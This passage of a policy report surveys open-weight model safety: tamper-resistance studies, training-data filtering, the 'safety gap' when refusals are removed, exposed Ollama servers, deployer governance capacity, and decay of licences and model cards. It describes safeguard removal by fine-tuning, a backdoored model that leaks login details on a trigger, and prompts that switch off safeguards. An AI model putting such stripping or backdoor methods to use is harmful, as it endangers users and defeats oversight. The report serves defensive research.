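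All 21 models had about 8 billion weights or fewer. In a smaller follow-up experiment, two other models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, were about as vulnerable. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences, and none withstood full-strength tampering while keeping the model useful. The defences did better against deliberately weakened tampering. Booster, once the researchers had tuned it, cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. That gives some hope for protecting users who damage a model by mistake, which is a more modest goal than stopping criminals.

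A model can look safe simply because it no longer works. To allow for this, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measured safety and ability together, every 100 steps during 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning. Safety, S, was the share of dangerous biology questions that the model got wrong, and capability, C, was its average score on three general tests. Their overall measure adds up the product of the two over the whole course of training:

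Tamper resistance = ∫ S(t) × C(t) dt

The measure multiplies safety by usefulness, so a model that is safe but useless scores badly. Of the eleven models, the one with TAR came last despite a very high safety score. A small Microsoft model with no special defence came first, and size seemed to make no difference. Each test had only 100 questions, so small gaps in the ranking mean little, but the model with TAR was well behind.

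### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training and TAR are both meant to suppress something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent a model from learning about dangerous biology by removing text about it from the training data.

Their filter had two stages. A simple program searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained too few of these words to raise concern and passed without further checks. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then classified the remaining documents as ones to keep or discard. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word list had flagged, about one in twelve, including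 a lot of harmless science.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on either filtered or unfiltered text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. In the harder of two formats for those questions, they did no better than chance.

The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after the main training had withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not increase their knowledge of dangerous biology either. The models had never learned that material, so a well-meaning user can't restore it by accident. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that scrambles a model's processing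 of harmful material.

However, a filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models the relevant paper's summary with each one. The filtered models then did about as well as the unfiltered one. This is a serious limit now that many AI systems can search the web. Circuit breaking helped in this test, but no combination of safeguards held up when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the information.

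O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a document can also read it without a model's help. That is a fair point about summarizing one document, but a model might also find and combine dozens of papers that a beginner couldn't follow. Casper and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, nobody has directly tested how much worse a model without the relevant knowledge does on complex real-world tasks than a model with it, when both have the same search tool.

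The experiment also measured factual knowledge in fairly small models that had no training as chatbots, so it doesn't show whether filtering would work as well in the largest open-weight models. Other evidence is mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for attitudes such as rudeness or a willingness to help criminals. OpenAI's researchers tested one form of filtering for gpt-oss, the open-weight model the company released in 2025, and found it ineffective. Hacking knowledge is probably a poor candidate for filtering, because defenders need much of it too.

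Developers also have to filter training data before or during the main training. A deployer worried about the knowledge in a model can't do this filtering later, and can only choose a model whose developer did it.

### The safety gap

How much a lost safeguard matters depends on what it kept the model from doing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure this through the "safety gap", the difference in how much dangerous help a model gives with and without its safeguards.

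Testing this directly would require a collection of real weapons questions with correct answers, which would be dangerous to publish. The researchers instead multiplied the model's accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions about related science by the share of openly dangerous requests it complied with. A model scores zero if it refuses every dangerous request or gets every science question wrong.

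The test covered Meta's Llama-3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy in biology rose with size, from around 55% to around 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. The score multiplies accuracy by compliance, so at 95% compliance the smallest and largest models would score about 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards in place, most models scored below 0.05 whatever their size.

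The gap therefore widened as the models grew, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models showed the same pattern. A developer who tests only the finished version of each model, with its refusals in place, would see roughly the same low risk at every size, even though the larger models were more capable of the tasks they refused. The researchers consider such tests misleading about what malicious users could do.

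The trend is more reliable than the exact scores. A model that knows nothing can still get about 25% on a four-option test by guessing. Knowing the science behind a weapon is also very different from helping someone build one. Some ways of removing safeguards made a model's ordinary answers noticeably worse. Both model families are old, and neither had safeguards designed to resist tampering. Still, refusals can hide what a model is able to do, whatever its exact scores.

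### What nobody has solved yet

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems with open-weight models. Ten concern the safeguards in the weights and how to test them, and the other six concern staged release and tracing where models go.

Nobody knows how well filtering training data works across many languages, or for images and video, or whether larger models need more of it because they learn more from each document. A model might also infer something dangerous from a collection of harmless facts. A developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long and expensive training run.

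Tamper-resistant training has more basic problems. Casper and colleagues find that when people other than a method's inventors test it, the best results are around several hundred training steps. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* comes from the filter's own designers, two of whom, Casper and O'Brien, are also the first two names on the paper listing these problems. Even thousands of steps might not stop many people, since running them may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Getting suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but nobody has established how big. An online essay, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, adds that capable AI assistants could do much of the engineering for an attacker, in which case safeguards would do little except raise the attacker's costs.

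Safeguards are also hard to test, because people can change a model in more ways than anyone can try, and researchers don't yet know which tests are essential and which are redundant. No one has a practical way to check the thousands of modified versions already online. Later work has made the task look larger. Hawkins and colleagues showed that the language of a test can change its result, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing safeguards only against retraining is too narrow for models that people run themselves.

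Casper and colleagues also read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and an earlier GLM model from Z.ai. Six reports mentioned removing unsafe training data, two of them in three sentences or fewer. None mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI reported testing how its model, gpt-oss, behaved after tampering. The other developers may have run such tests without publishing them, but a deployer choosing between their models cannot tell.

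## How well equipped are users to govern the models they run?

In October 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia published guidance for businesses that must supply their own controls for open-weight models. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, reports that the guidance covers 30 types of risk.

The two companies advise checking a model's cryptographic signature before testing how the model behaves. The signature confirms that the file is the one the developer published. Testing alone can miss sabotage. Researchers at the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model, so that it gave away a project's login details when a particular trigger appeared. Someone testing the model without knowing the trigger would probably have found nothing wrong.

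Some kinds of deployer can do much more of this work than others. The table compares four kinds on the five parts of governance capacity, based only on the staff and money each is likely to have.

| | Hobbyist | Small firm | Large bank or cloud company | Public authority in a low-income country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tries the model out | Asks some trial questions or hires a consultant | Employs testers | Relies on a supplier or donor |
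| Monitoring | Reads the replies on screen | Keeps logs that few people read | Has security staff and automatic alerts | May keep logs but lacks people to read them |
| Correction | Downloads another version | Waits for its supplier | Retrains or replaces the model | Needs the supplier or a new contract |
| Incident response | Has no plan | Leaves it to the owner | Has a dedicated team and lawyers | Uses its ordinary complaints office, if it has one |
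| Authority to stop the system | Can stop it at once | Can stop it the same day, but may lose sales | Has clear rules, but may need several approvals | May need approval from a ministry |

Evidence on what these deployers do is uneven. Surveys cover small and large firms but not hobbyists, and direct evidence about public authorities in low-income countries is missing.

### What a scan of the internet found

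A hobbyist who experiments alone at home needs little governance because a bad answer reaches nobody else, but needs more once strangers can use the model.

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. By default it accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting can open it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, spent 293 days looking for exposed Ollama servers with Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet. Its *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

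Most of these servers came and went. More than a third appeared only once in the 7.23 million observations, while a persistent core of about 23,000 servers accounted for roughly three-quarters of the observations. About 32% of the servers were on telecom and home networks, and another 32% were with the largest cloud companies. Those on telecom and home networks stored more models on average but were less often running one. That pattern fits hobbyists who collect models to try out, but it could also fit a small office that turns its computers off at night.

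Forty-eight percent of the servers advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or fetch files through other software. SentinelLABS considered this the most serious risk when combined with weak access controls, because a stranger could ask such a model to summarise private documents. However, a server can advertise the feature without having any tools connected, so the share that could cause harm through tools is probably lower.

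At least 201 servers, about one in 870, used standard prompts that switch off a model's safeguards. The true number is higher because the researchers could count only the prompts that were visible. Such a prompt is also unnecessary for anyone running a model whose refusals have already been removed. Still, most exposed servers seem more likely to result from carelessness than from a plan to misuse them.

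Careless users can also enable harm. SentinelLABS points out that criminals can use an exposed server to write spam or phishing messages while its owner pays for the electricity. If the server is in a home, malicious traffic can also appear to come from an ordinary household. The owner probably keeps no useful logs and may never find out.

The researchers could not classify 16% of the servers by type of provider, or 19% by type of network. SentinelLABS treats this as an enforcement problem, since authorities can see a server but can't identify the person responsible for it. The percentages probably understate that problem, because knowing that a server is on a home broadband network doesn't tell an outsider whose home it is.

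These figures don't show how most people run open-weight models, because the scan could find only servers that answered requests from the internet. It missed everyone who kept Ollama's default setting and every company whose models are behind a firewall. Those users may be more careful, and nobody knows how many there are. The total may also count some computers more than once, because home internet addresses often change.

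Other counts differ. NewMaxx (2026), a technology writer, cites the security firm Cyera's estimate of about 300,000 exposed Ollama servers in May 2026, but different methods could explain much of the increase. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) confirmed only one exposed Ollama server, but its search mostly covered home routers and similar equipment, which rarely run language models. The study warns against concluding that exposure is rare elsewhere. It also found that an open connection of the right type doesn't prove that a language model is behind it.

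### Governance inversion

SentinelLABS argues from its results that exposed open-weight models create a "governance inversion". Regulators are used to services that one company runs with parts from many suppliers. An online shop might use software from hundreds of sources, but a customer or regulator with a complaint can go to the shop. Exposed open-weight models have the opposite structure. They come from a few releases by a few developers, but thousands of people run them on home networks and in server rooms, so responsibility for running them is spread out.

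The scan supports the second half of this argument well. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the three most common model families however the researchers counted, and about 48% of servers used the same compression format. A flaw in how compressed models handle certain text could therefore affect a large share of the servers at once, and thousands of unconnected operators would each have to fix it.

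A flaw in Ollama known as Bleeding Llama shows how hard it can be for users to keep their servers secure. It let an outsider read a server's memory, including passwords and other people's conversations. NewMaxx reports that Ollama's makers released a fix on 25 February 2026 but did not label it a security update in the release notes, so many operators never realised they needed it. The flaw did not get an official identifier, which security teams use to track such problems, until 28 April, so even a diligent hobbyist could have run a vulnerable server for two months without knowing it.

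The idea of governance inversion is less helpful in deciding what anyone should do. Meta neither chose nor can change the setting that exposes somebody's home computer. Ollama's makers have more influence over it than Meta or most regulators, but they are neither the model's developer nor its deployer. SentinelLABS does not conclude that developers should stop publishing weights, and accepts that openness allows research and uses that closed services cannot match.

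The most common size among the exposed models was 8 to 14 billion weights, and most were also heavily compressed. They were far less capable than GLM-5.3, but the earlier fine-tuning and compression studies suggest that the developer's test results may not apply to them.

### What companies say they do

Companies seem to have written rules for using AI faster than they have learned to monitor it. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), 75% of organisations had a policy on using AI, but only 54% had a plan for responding to incidents. Only 48% monitored their working AI systems for accuracy, misuse and changes in behaviour over time, and just 9% of small companies did so.

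Some of those small companies may have had little to monitor, since only 30% of all the organisations had put a generative AI system into regular use. Lack of money may not be the only reason. The most common obstacle, which 45% of respondents named, was pressure to launch quickly.

Official British surveys, which try to represent all businesses, also find that size matters. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) asked about incidents and suppliers as well as AI:

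| Practice | Firms with up to 9 staff | Firms with 250 or more staff |
|---|---|---|
| Formal plan for responding to a cyber incident | 21% | 76% |
| Review of the security risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 48% |

These are ordinary security practices, but a firm without a plan for a stolen password is unlikely to have one for a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose. Among businesses that were using AI, adopting it or considering it, 24% had security practices for managing its risks and a third had no plans to introduce any, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Actual users may have done somewhat better, since businesses that were only considering AI had less reason to prepare.

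The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found that 17% of businesses using AI had no policy on it. Even among large businesses, only 56% had a formal written policy. Size may matter less in Ireland, where Trinity College Dublin's *AI Economy Report 2026* (2026) found that most organisations had minimal oversight of their AI systems and that large organisations were not ahead of smaller ones in developing policies or governance.

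Stopping an AI system may be harder than writing a policy for it. In 2026, ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled European companies. Most could not quickly halt a malfunctioning AI system or explain why it had failed, according to OECD's *European Companies Face AI Governance Gaps Amid Rapid Adoption* (2026). A company that takes all its bookings through an AI system, for example, needs another way to take them if it shuts the system down.

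Companies may also overestimate themselves. *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes Schellman's survey of 525 US professionals. Some 90% of their organisations had budgeted for AI governance and 74% believed they could pass an AI audit, but Schellman judged only 27% ready. Schellman sells audits, so it benefits if companies worry about failing one. Surveys that take respondents at their word, however, can overstate how much governance companies do. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (IAPP, 2025), from an association of privacy professionals, found that 77% of organisations were "currently working on" AI governance, which could mean anything from employing a team of testers to holding one meeting.

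Customers often have no formal way to complain. The Australian government's *AI adoption insights* (2026) found that smaller businesses were much less likely to have a formal process for customers to raise concerns about AI than to have internal safeguards. In the dental example, the patient who got the wrong dose might be the first to discover the fault, and the practice would need a way to report it to the software company.

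These surveys all cover AI in general, so they can't show whether companies that run open weights are better or worse prepared than subscribers to a closed service. A company that runs its own model may be more skilled, but it also has more to do, since no provider is watching for misuse. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide from the law firm Cooley, therefore advises companies that host models themselves to arrange human review, documentation and technical checks of the outputs.

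### Why monitoring is difficult

Even if users were more willing to govern their models, some of the problems in these surveys would remain. In spring 2025, CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops to ask more than 200 people from government, business and universities what made it hard to monitor AI systems in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) combined their answers with a review of 87 papers in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4.

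Participants said that some organisations might avoid monitoring because of its cost, especially if people had to review the outputs. They also found it hard to hire experts or train existing staff. One participant warned that an organisation without enough experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence", because it wouldn't know what to look for.

Even with enough money and staff, users would still face practical questions. Participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring, and some did not know what to measure or what to do after finding something unusual. Checking whether replies are correct also requires a set of correct answers, which often doesn't exist. The dental software company could build one for questions about painkillers with a pharmacist's help, but patients would ask about many other things.

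Monitoring can also conflict with privacy. A clinic might choose an open-weight model so that patients' messages never leave the building, but then have to store those messages and have somebody read them to check how well the model works. The clinic could delete names first, but Rao and colleagues note that other details in a log can still identify people.

Open weights make broad monitoring harder. One of Rao and colleagues' participants described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Participants repeatedly asked who should do the monitoring and who should fix any problems found, and Rao and colleagues left both questions open.

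The workshops' list of difficulties doesn't show how common each one is or how much monitoring costs. It is still useful because many participants built, deployed or tested AI systems for a living, and if they don't know what to measure, a dental practice is unlikely to know either.

### The fixed cost of testing

Small deployers are also at a disadvantage because much of the cost of a test is the same whether a product has ten users or ten million. Somebody has to write the questions, find the correct answers and decide what counts as a failure.

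The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a thousand companies sell AI medical assistants. Designing a good test for such an assistant costs $40,000, mostly for experts' time, and running the test on one version of a model and reading the replies costs $5,000.

| Arrangement | Total cost | Cost per company |
|---|---|---|
| One developer tests a single closed model that every company uses | $45,000 | $45 |
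| Every company designs a test and runs it on its own modified version | $45 million | $45,000 |
| The companies share one test design, and each runs it on its own version | $5.04 million | $5,040 |

If F is the cost of designing the test, V the cost of running it on one version, and N the number of companies, the three totals are F + V, N × (F + V) and F + (N × V). Sharing the design saves almost $40 million, but each company must still pay to test its own version and to retest after every change to the model.

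Designing and running its own test would cost a company about $45,000, which is 9% of revenue for a business with sales of $500,000 a year and 0.00045% for a bank with revenue of $10 billion. The bank would probably want a far more thorough test, but even one that cost a hundred times as much would take only 0.045% of its revenue.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to small companies, because the developer's $45,000 test would not cover all thousand products. Rao and colleagues stress that what to monitor depends on how people use a system, and a test for dental patients is little use to a company that serves farmers. A deployer can therefore often use a narrower test than the developer needs. The dental software company, for example, has more reason to check doses than to find out whether its assistant could help someone hack a power station.

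The cost also depends on who does the work. If the software company sells its system to 500 dental practices, one test can serve all of them, and hiring a tester for each practice would be wasteful. A small business that downloads and modifies a model for itself is worst off, since it has nobody to share the cost with.

### When the deployer knows more than the developer

Some large deployers probably have more capacity than the developers whose models they use. Microsoft, for instance, is far larger than Z.ai. When Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud service, it said the model had gone through red-teaming, other safety tests and security reviews. VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* describes these checks, which also include looking for backdoors and signs of tampering.

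A cloud company can also restore many of the controls that an open-weight release leaves out. A small firm that rents an open-weight model from such a company gets some of the protection of a closed service and shares the cost with many other customers, but it gives up some of the privacy and independence that make open weights attractive.

This evidence shows that Microsoft did a lot of testing, but it does not show that Microsoft did more than DeepSeek. The description also comes from Microsoft itself, which sells access to the model. Microsoft warns that no scan can detect every malicious action, and tells customers to decide for themselves whether to trust a model's provider.

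Banks are harder to assess because the survey figures for large firms cover all kinds of business, and direct evidence about banks that run open-weight models is lacking. Banks already employ people to check the statistical models behind lending decisions, which should help. But those staff are used to models that produce a number, which are easier to check than a system that can produce almost any text.

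### Governments that can test models and governments that can't

A competent national testing institute can do some of this work for everyone. Britain's AISI, the US CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute have all tested open-weight models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists further efforts, including Singapore's programme for testing generative AI and a set of safety tests from an institute in Beijing. Several countries' testing bodies also belong to an international network that runs joint tests.

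The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, rated 24 countries on 22 measures of readiness for advanced AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. About two-thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Fewer than 40% had them for red-teaming and safety audits, and about a fifth had them for limiting what AI systems may do once in use. The share was below 30% for a measure that includes the governance of open-source AI. These governments had generally made more progress on writing rules than on checking whether a model follows them.

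High-income countries were better prepared overall. The poorest group was weakest in technical testing and in working out who is responsible for what. The report attributes uneven progress in safety research and red-teaming to the fact that both depend on specialist teams, tools built up over time and steady funding.

That comparison rests on little evidence about poor countries. Only three of the 24 countries were low-income or lower-middle-income, and each received only four ratings for technical testing. The researchers relied on published documents, so they could have underrated a government that tests models without announcing it. They also warn readers not to treat the results as a ranking.

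Governments without an institute can read what the others publish, since test results for a public model are valid in any country. But foreign institutes study what worries their own governments, and so far they have looked most closely at hacking. A health ministry that fine-tunes a model to answer questions in Swahili needs to know whether its advice in that language is safe, and the studies of multilingual fine-tuning suggest that the ministry can't learn this from an English test of the original model.

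The World Internet Conference assessed national arrangements, not individual offices that run models, so its ratings are only indirect evidence about such a ministry. Even in a rich country like the US, many federal agencies lacked critical capacity to oversee algorithms, according to earlier research cited by Rao and colleagues, and those agencies can at least ask CAISI for help. A free model that no foreign company can switch off is attractive to a ministry with a small budget, even if nobody there has the training to test it.

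## Do the developer's rules and warnings travel with the model?

An organisation that can't test a model has to rely on what the developer wrote about it. Developers usually publish a licence and a model card with the weights. The licence sets out what people may do with the model and sometimes forbids certain uses. The model card describes the model's purpose, test results and known limits.

Neither document is part of the weights. Someone who fine-tunes a model and uploads the result creates a new page for it, and the licence terms and warnings appear there only if that person includes them. In the dental example, the software company downloaded the compressed version, so it may have read only the second volunteer's page.

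### What licences allow and forbid

The most common licences for open-weight models, MIT and Apache 2.0, are ordinary software licences. They are permissive, meaning they let anyone use, change, share and sell the model for any purpose. People who pass it on must include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. These licences also disclaim warranties, so the developer promises nothing about how well the model works.

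Other licences restrict what people do with the model. The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) include a list of banned uses, such as surveillance or spreading misinformation. The version that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion also restricts some medical and legal uses. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 requires users to follow a separate use policy and requires anyone who passes the model on to include a notice naming the licence. An earlier Llama policy bans fake reviews and requires people to tell end users about any known dangers of their AI system.

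Some terms depend on who the user is. According to a copy of the Llama 4 policy kept by AboutCode, a project that catalogues licences, people and companies based in the European Union may not use Meta's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A German company that downloaded a derivative with the wrong label might not know that it was excluded.

Restrictions cover only a minority of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. In 2025, models with open-use licences accounted for about 55% of downloads, models with a use policy for about 10%, and models with no documented licence for 31%.

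Some developers combine a permissive licence with a use policy, which causes legal problems. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and has a usage policy on its website that the model cards don't mention. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that such a policy can't be added to Apache 2.0, because the licence already grants broad rights and lists every condition for redistributing the work.

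### Who could enforce a restriction

Normally only the developer, or whoever else granted the licence, can enforce its terms, so the dental patient probably could not sue a volunteer for breaking them.

Even the developer would face obstacles to enforcing its terms. Licences of this kind rely largely on copyright, which generally requires a human author, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights. A separate use policy binds people only if they agreed to it or had fair notice of it, and US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Meta has a stronger case against people who accepted its conditions before downloading Llama, but someone who gets a derivative from a third party's page may never see those conditions. The developer also has to find out about violations, and Meta relies partly on other people to report them to an email address it publishes.

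Meta seems to have enforced its terms at least once, although the evidence is thin. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that the Heretic project removed all its Llama derivatives from its online repositories after receiving a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf. According to AI Productivity, the legal claims are not fully public, so it is unclear whether Meta objected to a forbidden use or to something else. The notice worked because Heretic had public repositories and someone who responded to the notice.

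### How quickly restrictions disappear

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how long use restrictions stay visible as people build on each other's models. In October 2025 they collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face. They used labels, model cards and naming habits to work out which models were built from others, and found 1,033,781 links between a model and another made directly from it.

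A program then searched the licence texts for wording that restricts use, such as "must not" near "surveillance". It was right about 95% of the time on a test set of 200 licences. Xu and colleagues started with 1,916 original models that had visible restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away. Each step is one round of modification, so the first volunteer's dental model is one step from the original and the compressed version is two.

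The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. If h is the number of steps, the fitted curve is:

Share still visible = 0.5^(h / 1.31)

This gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. If the dental model came from a restricted original and its history was typical, the software company had roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing a restriction on the version it downloaded. Descendants of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all lost restrictions quickly, though at somewhat different rates.

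Xu and colleagues also measured whether someone with only the public records could work out which restrictions apply to a model. They sorted the models into four audit states:

| Audit state | What the public records show |
|---|---|
| Decidable | Enough evidence to tell whether a restriction applies |
| Inconsistent | A permissive licence on a model whose ancestor has a RAIL-type licence that should pass to derivatives |
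| Undecidable–Missing | No usable licence information for the model itself |
| Undecidable–Ambiguous | A licence for the model, but missing information about an ancestor, or a merger of restricted and unrestricted models that the records don't resolve |

They counted decidable and inconsistent models as auditable because an auditor can reach a conclusion about either. This measure is separate from the half-life, so a derivative that has dropped its restriction can still be auditable if its history is clear. A derivative that still shows a restriction can be ambiguous if it also descends from an unlabelled model.

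Only 38% of models were auditable after one step. The share rose above half at some of the next three steps, perhaps because many first-step derivatives are one-off experiments with little documentation and people prefer to build on better-documented ones. It then fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven. Xu and colleagues define the "governance horizon" as the first step at which no more than 20% of models are auditable, here step seven.

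That number depends on the threshold they chose. A threshold of 10% also gives seven steps and 30% gives six, but 40% gives just one. The problem also starts well before the seventh step. Xu and colleagues note that the first few steps contain the most models, and most models one step from an original were already not auditable.

Licence terms seem to get lost mostly because people leave the licence out. Missing information was the main reason that models several steps down from the original could not be audited. People also relabel licences, deliberately or by mistake. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that the licence had changed in about 15%, usually towards fewer restrictions.

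When people who modified Google's earlier Gemma models changed the licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT. Many of these changes may have broken Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which let modifiers add their own terms only if those terms don't conflict with Google's. Google itself later released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, as it announced in *Gemma 4* (2026).

Merging complicates licensing further because the parent models may have different licences. Xu and colleagues found that 6.6% of merged models with both restricted and unrestricted parents had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% of those whose parents with known terms were all restricted. The difference is small, and the models' ages may explain part of it.

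### Why ordinary software does better

Xu and colleagues made a similar measurement for PyPI, the main public collection of Python software packages. They started with packages under the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute modified versions to share the source code on the same terms. They then followed the packages that depended on these, directly or through other packages, and scored each licence from 0 (permissive) to 1 (strictest).

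The average score fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between about 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three steps. It rose at step six, but only 80 packages were six steps away. Restrictions on AI models, by contrast, kept declining towards zero.

A software package normally lists the packages it needs in a file that other programs can read. Anyone can use that list to find those packages and their licences, even if the maker wrote nothing else about them. A modified model has no such list, so tracing it to the original model and its licence depends on what the modifier chooses to write.

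The comparison is only rough, because Xu and colleagues measured how strict the software licences were, not whether they were auditable. At the first step down the chain, the software scores also fell at least as sharply as the share of models with visible restrictions. The two differ only further down the chain, where there are fewer models. Programmers have had decades to develop tools and habits for complying with the GPL, and this may matter as much as the list of dependencies.

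### Simulated remedies

Xu and colleagues then simulated three rules that a platform such as Hugging Face could apply to models with missing licence information. The first gives an unlabelled model its ancestors' strictest terms. The second copies the ancestors' terms only when they all agree. The third, a mandatory declaration, gives every affected model a definite status, using its ancestors' terms where possible and otherwise treating it as restricted.

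The table shows the average governance horizon, in steps, over 500 simulated runs:

| Share of unlabelled models covered | Strictest ancestor | Ancestors that agree | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 19.8 |
| 100% | Over 30 | Over 30 | Over 30 |

Inheritance does little at first because many unlabelled models have no labelled ancestor to inherit from. Each of them also makes the models derived from it ambiguous. Mandatory declaration gives these models a status too, so it helps sooner. Individual runs at 75% varied widely around the averages. Under every rule, some barely moved the horizon while others pushed it beyond 30 steps.

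The simulation probably overstates the benefit of mandatory declaration, because it treats every declared status as good evidence. In practice, people in a hurry might pick the first licence on the menu. Treating a model as restricted when nobody knows its history also fills gaps in the records with entries that may be wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that labels can help in the first few steps, but that restrictions will survive further only if some technical record of a model's origin travels with it.

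### From a model into a product

Even more restrictions disappear when somebody builds a model into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from a training dataset to a model on Hugging Face and then to an application on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Applications kept the model's AI-specific licence, a category that includes RAIL and Llama's, only 4.2% of the time. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used the model and stated a licence had dropped StarCoder's.

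An earlier study of a different sample, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found an even lower survival rate of 0.4%. It also notes that AI-specific licences commonly allow an application's own code to have a different licence, as long as the application includes the model's original terms. A permissive label on the dental booking system would therefore not be a violation in itself, but leaving out the model's terms could be. Both studies tracked labels, so they can't show how many companies knew about the restrictions or followed them.

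People also neglect the simple duties in permissive licences, so developers of these applications may not be trying to escape restrictions. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 95.8% of models labelled with a common permissive licence did not include its full text. When a model came with the proper notices, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept them. Copying a text file takes almost no effort, so part of the explanation must be that many people don't think about licences when they reuse a model.

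### What model cards leave out

A licence might bar the dental software company from using a model for medical advice, but it would not include the model's error rate on doses, which belongs in a model card.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 85% stated a licence, but only 21.2% had a use policy mentioned in the card or licence. About three-quarters had some safety information.

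That last figure may be too high, because the researchers searched the cards for keywords. Their list for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers included "capabilities", so a card that only promoted a model's capabilities could count.

The safety sections often contained general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining what the developer had tested or when the model failed. The cards also rarely disclosed whether another AI system had influenced the model. A developer can train a model on text that a different model wrote, or use another model to grade its answers, and the new model may pick up habits of refusal or bias that someone choosing a model would not know to check for.

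The amount of safety documentation depended mostly on the developer, with Meta and Google providing more than Alibaba did for Qwen. More popular models did not have better documentation, so a small firm could easily be wrong if it picks the most downloaded model on the assumption that somebody must have checked it.

Model cards also get shorter as people modify models. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was on average about twice as long as its derivative's, and that about 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording suggests they were generated automatically. Some of the shortening may be harmless, since people who modify a model can link to the original card instead of repeating it, but the original card doesn't describe how the modified model behaves.

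The researchers who examined the 500 models propose a standard safety card. It would record where a model came from, which other models influenced it, how the developer trained its safety behaviour, and how it responds to harmful requests made directly, through role-play or over a long conversation. One section records whether anyone has evaluated the model for medical harm. If the original developer had entered "no", the dental software company would at least have known that it needed to test the doses itself. The card also includes a warning that its results apply only to the release it covers, and an instruction for modifiers to update or replace the card.

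They also propose standard use policies and a licence based on Apache 2.0 that would include a use policy and require people to pass on the model card. This would remove the conflict between permissive licences and use policies. However, most people who publish models already ignore the requirement to include a licence text, so they might ignore a requirement to include a card too. Filling in a long safety card takes much more work than copying a file, and hobbyists who compress models have little reason to do it.

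### Lost paperwork and lost accountability

These studies show that restrictions and warnings become harder to find, but not that people break more rules as a result. A fraudster who downloads Llama directly from Meta can read the restrictions and ignore them, while a hospital that uses a badly labelled derivative may break none of the original developer's rules.

A restriction that has disappeared from a model's page may also still apply. Xu and colleagues stress that their horizon is the limit of what can be learned from public records, and that legal obligations don't end after seven steps. A court could order the people involved to hand over private records, and might use them to reconstruct a history that the study would have counted as undecidable.

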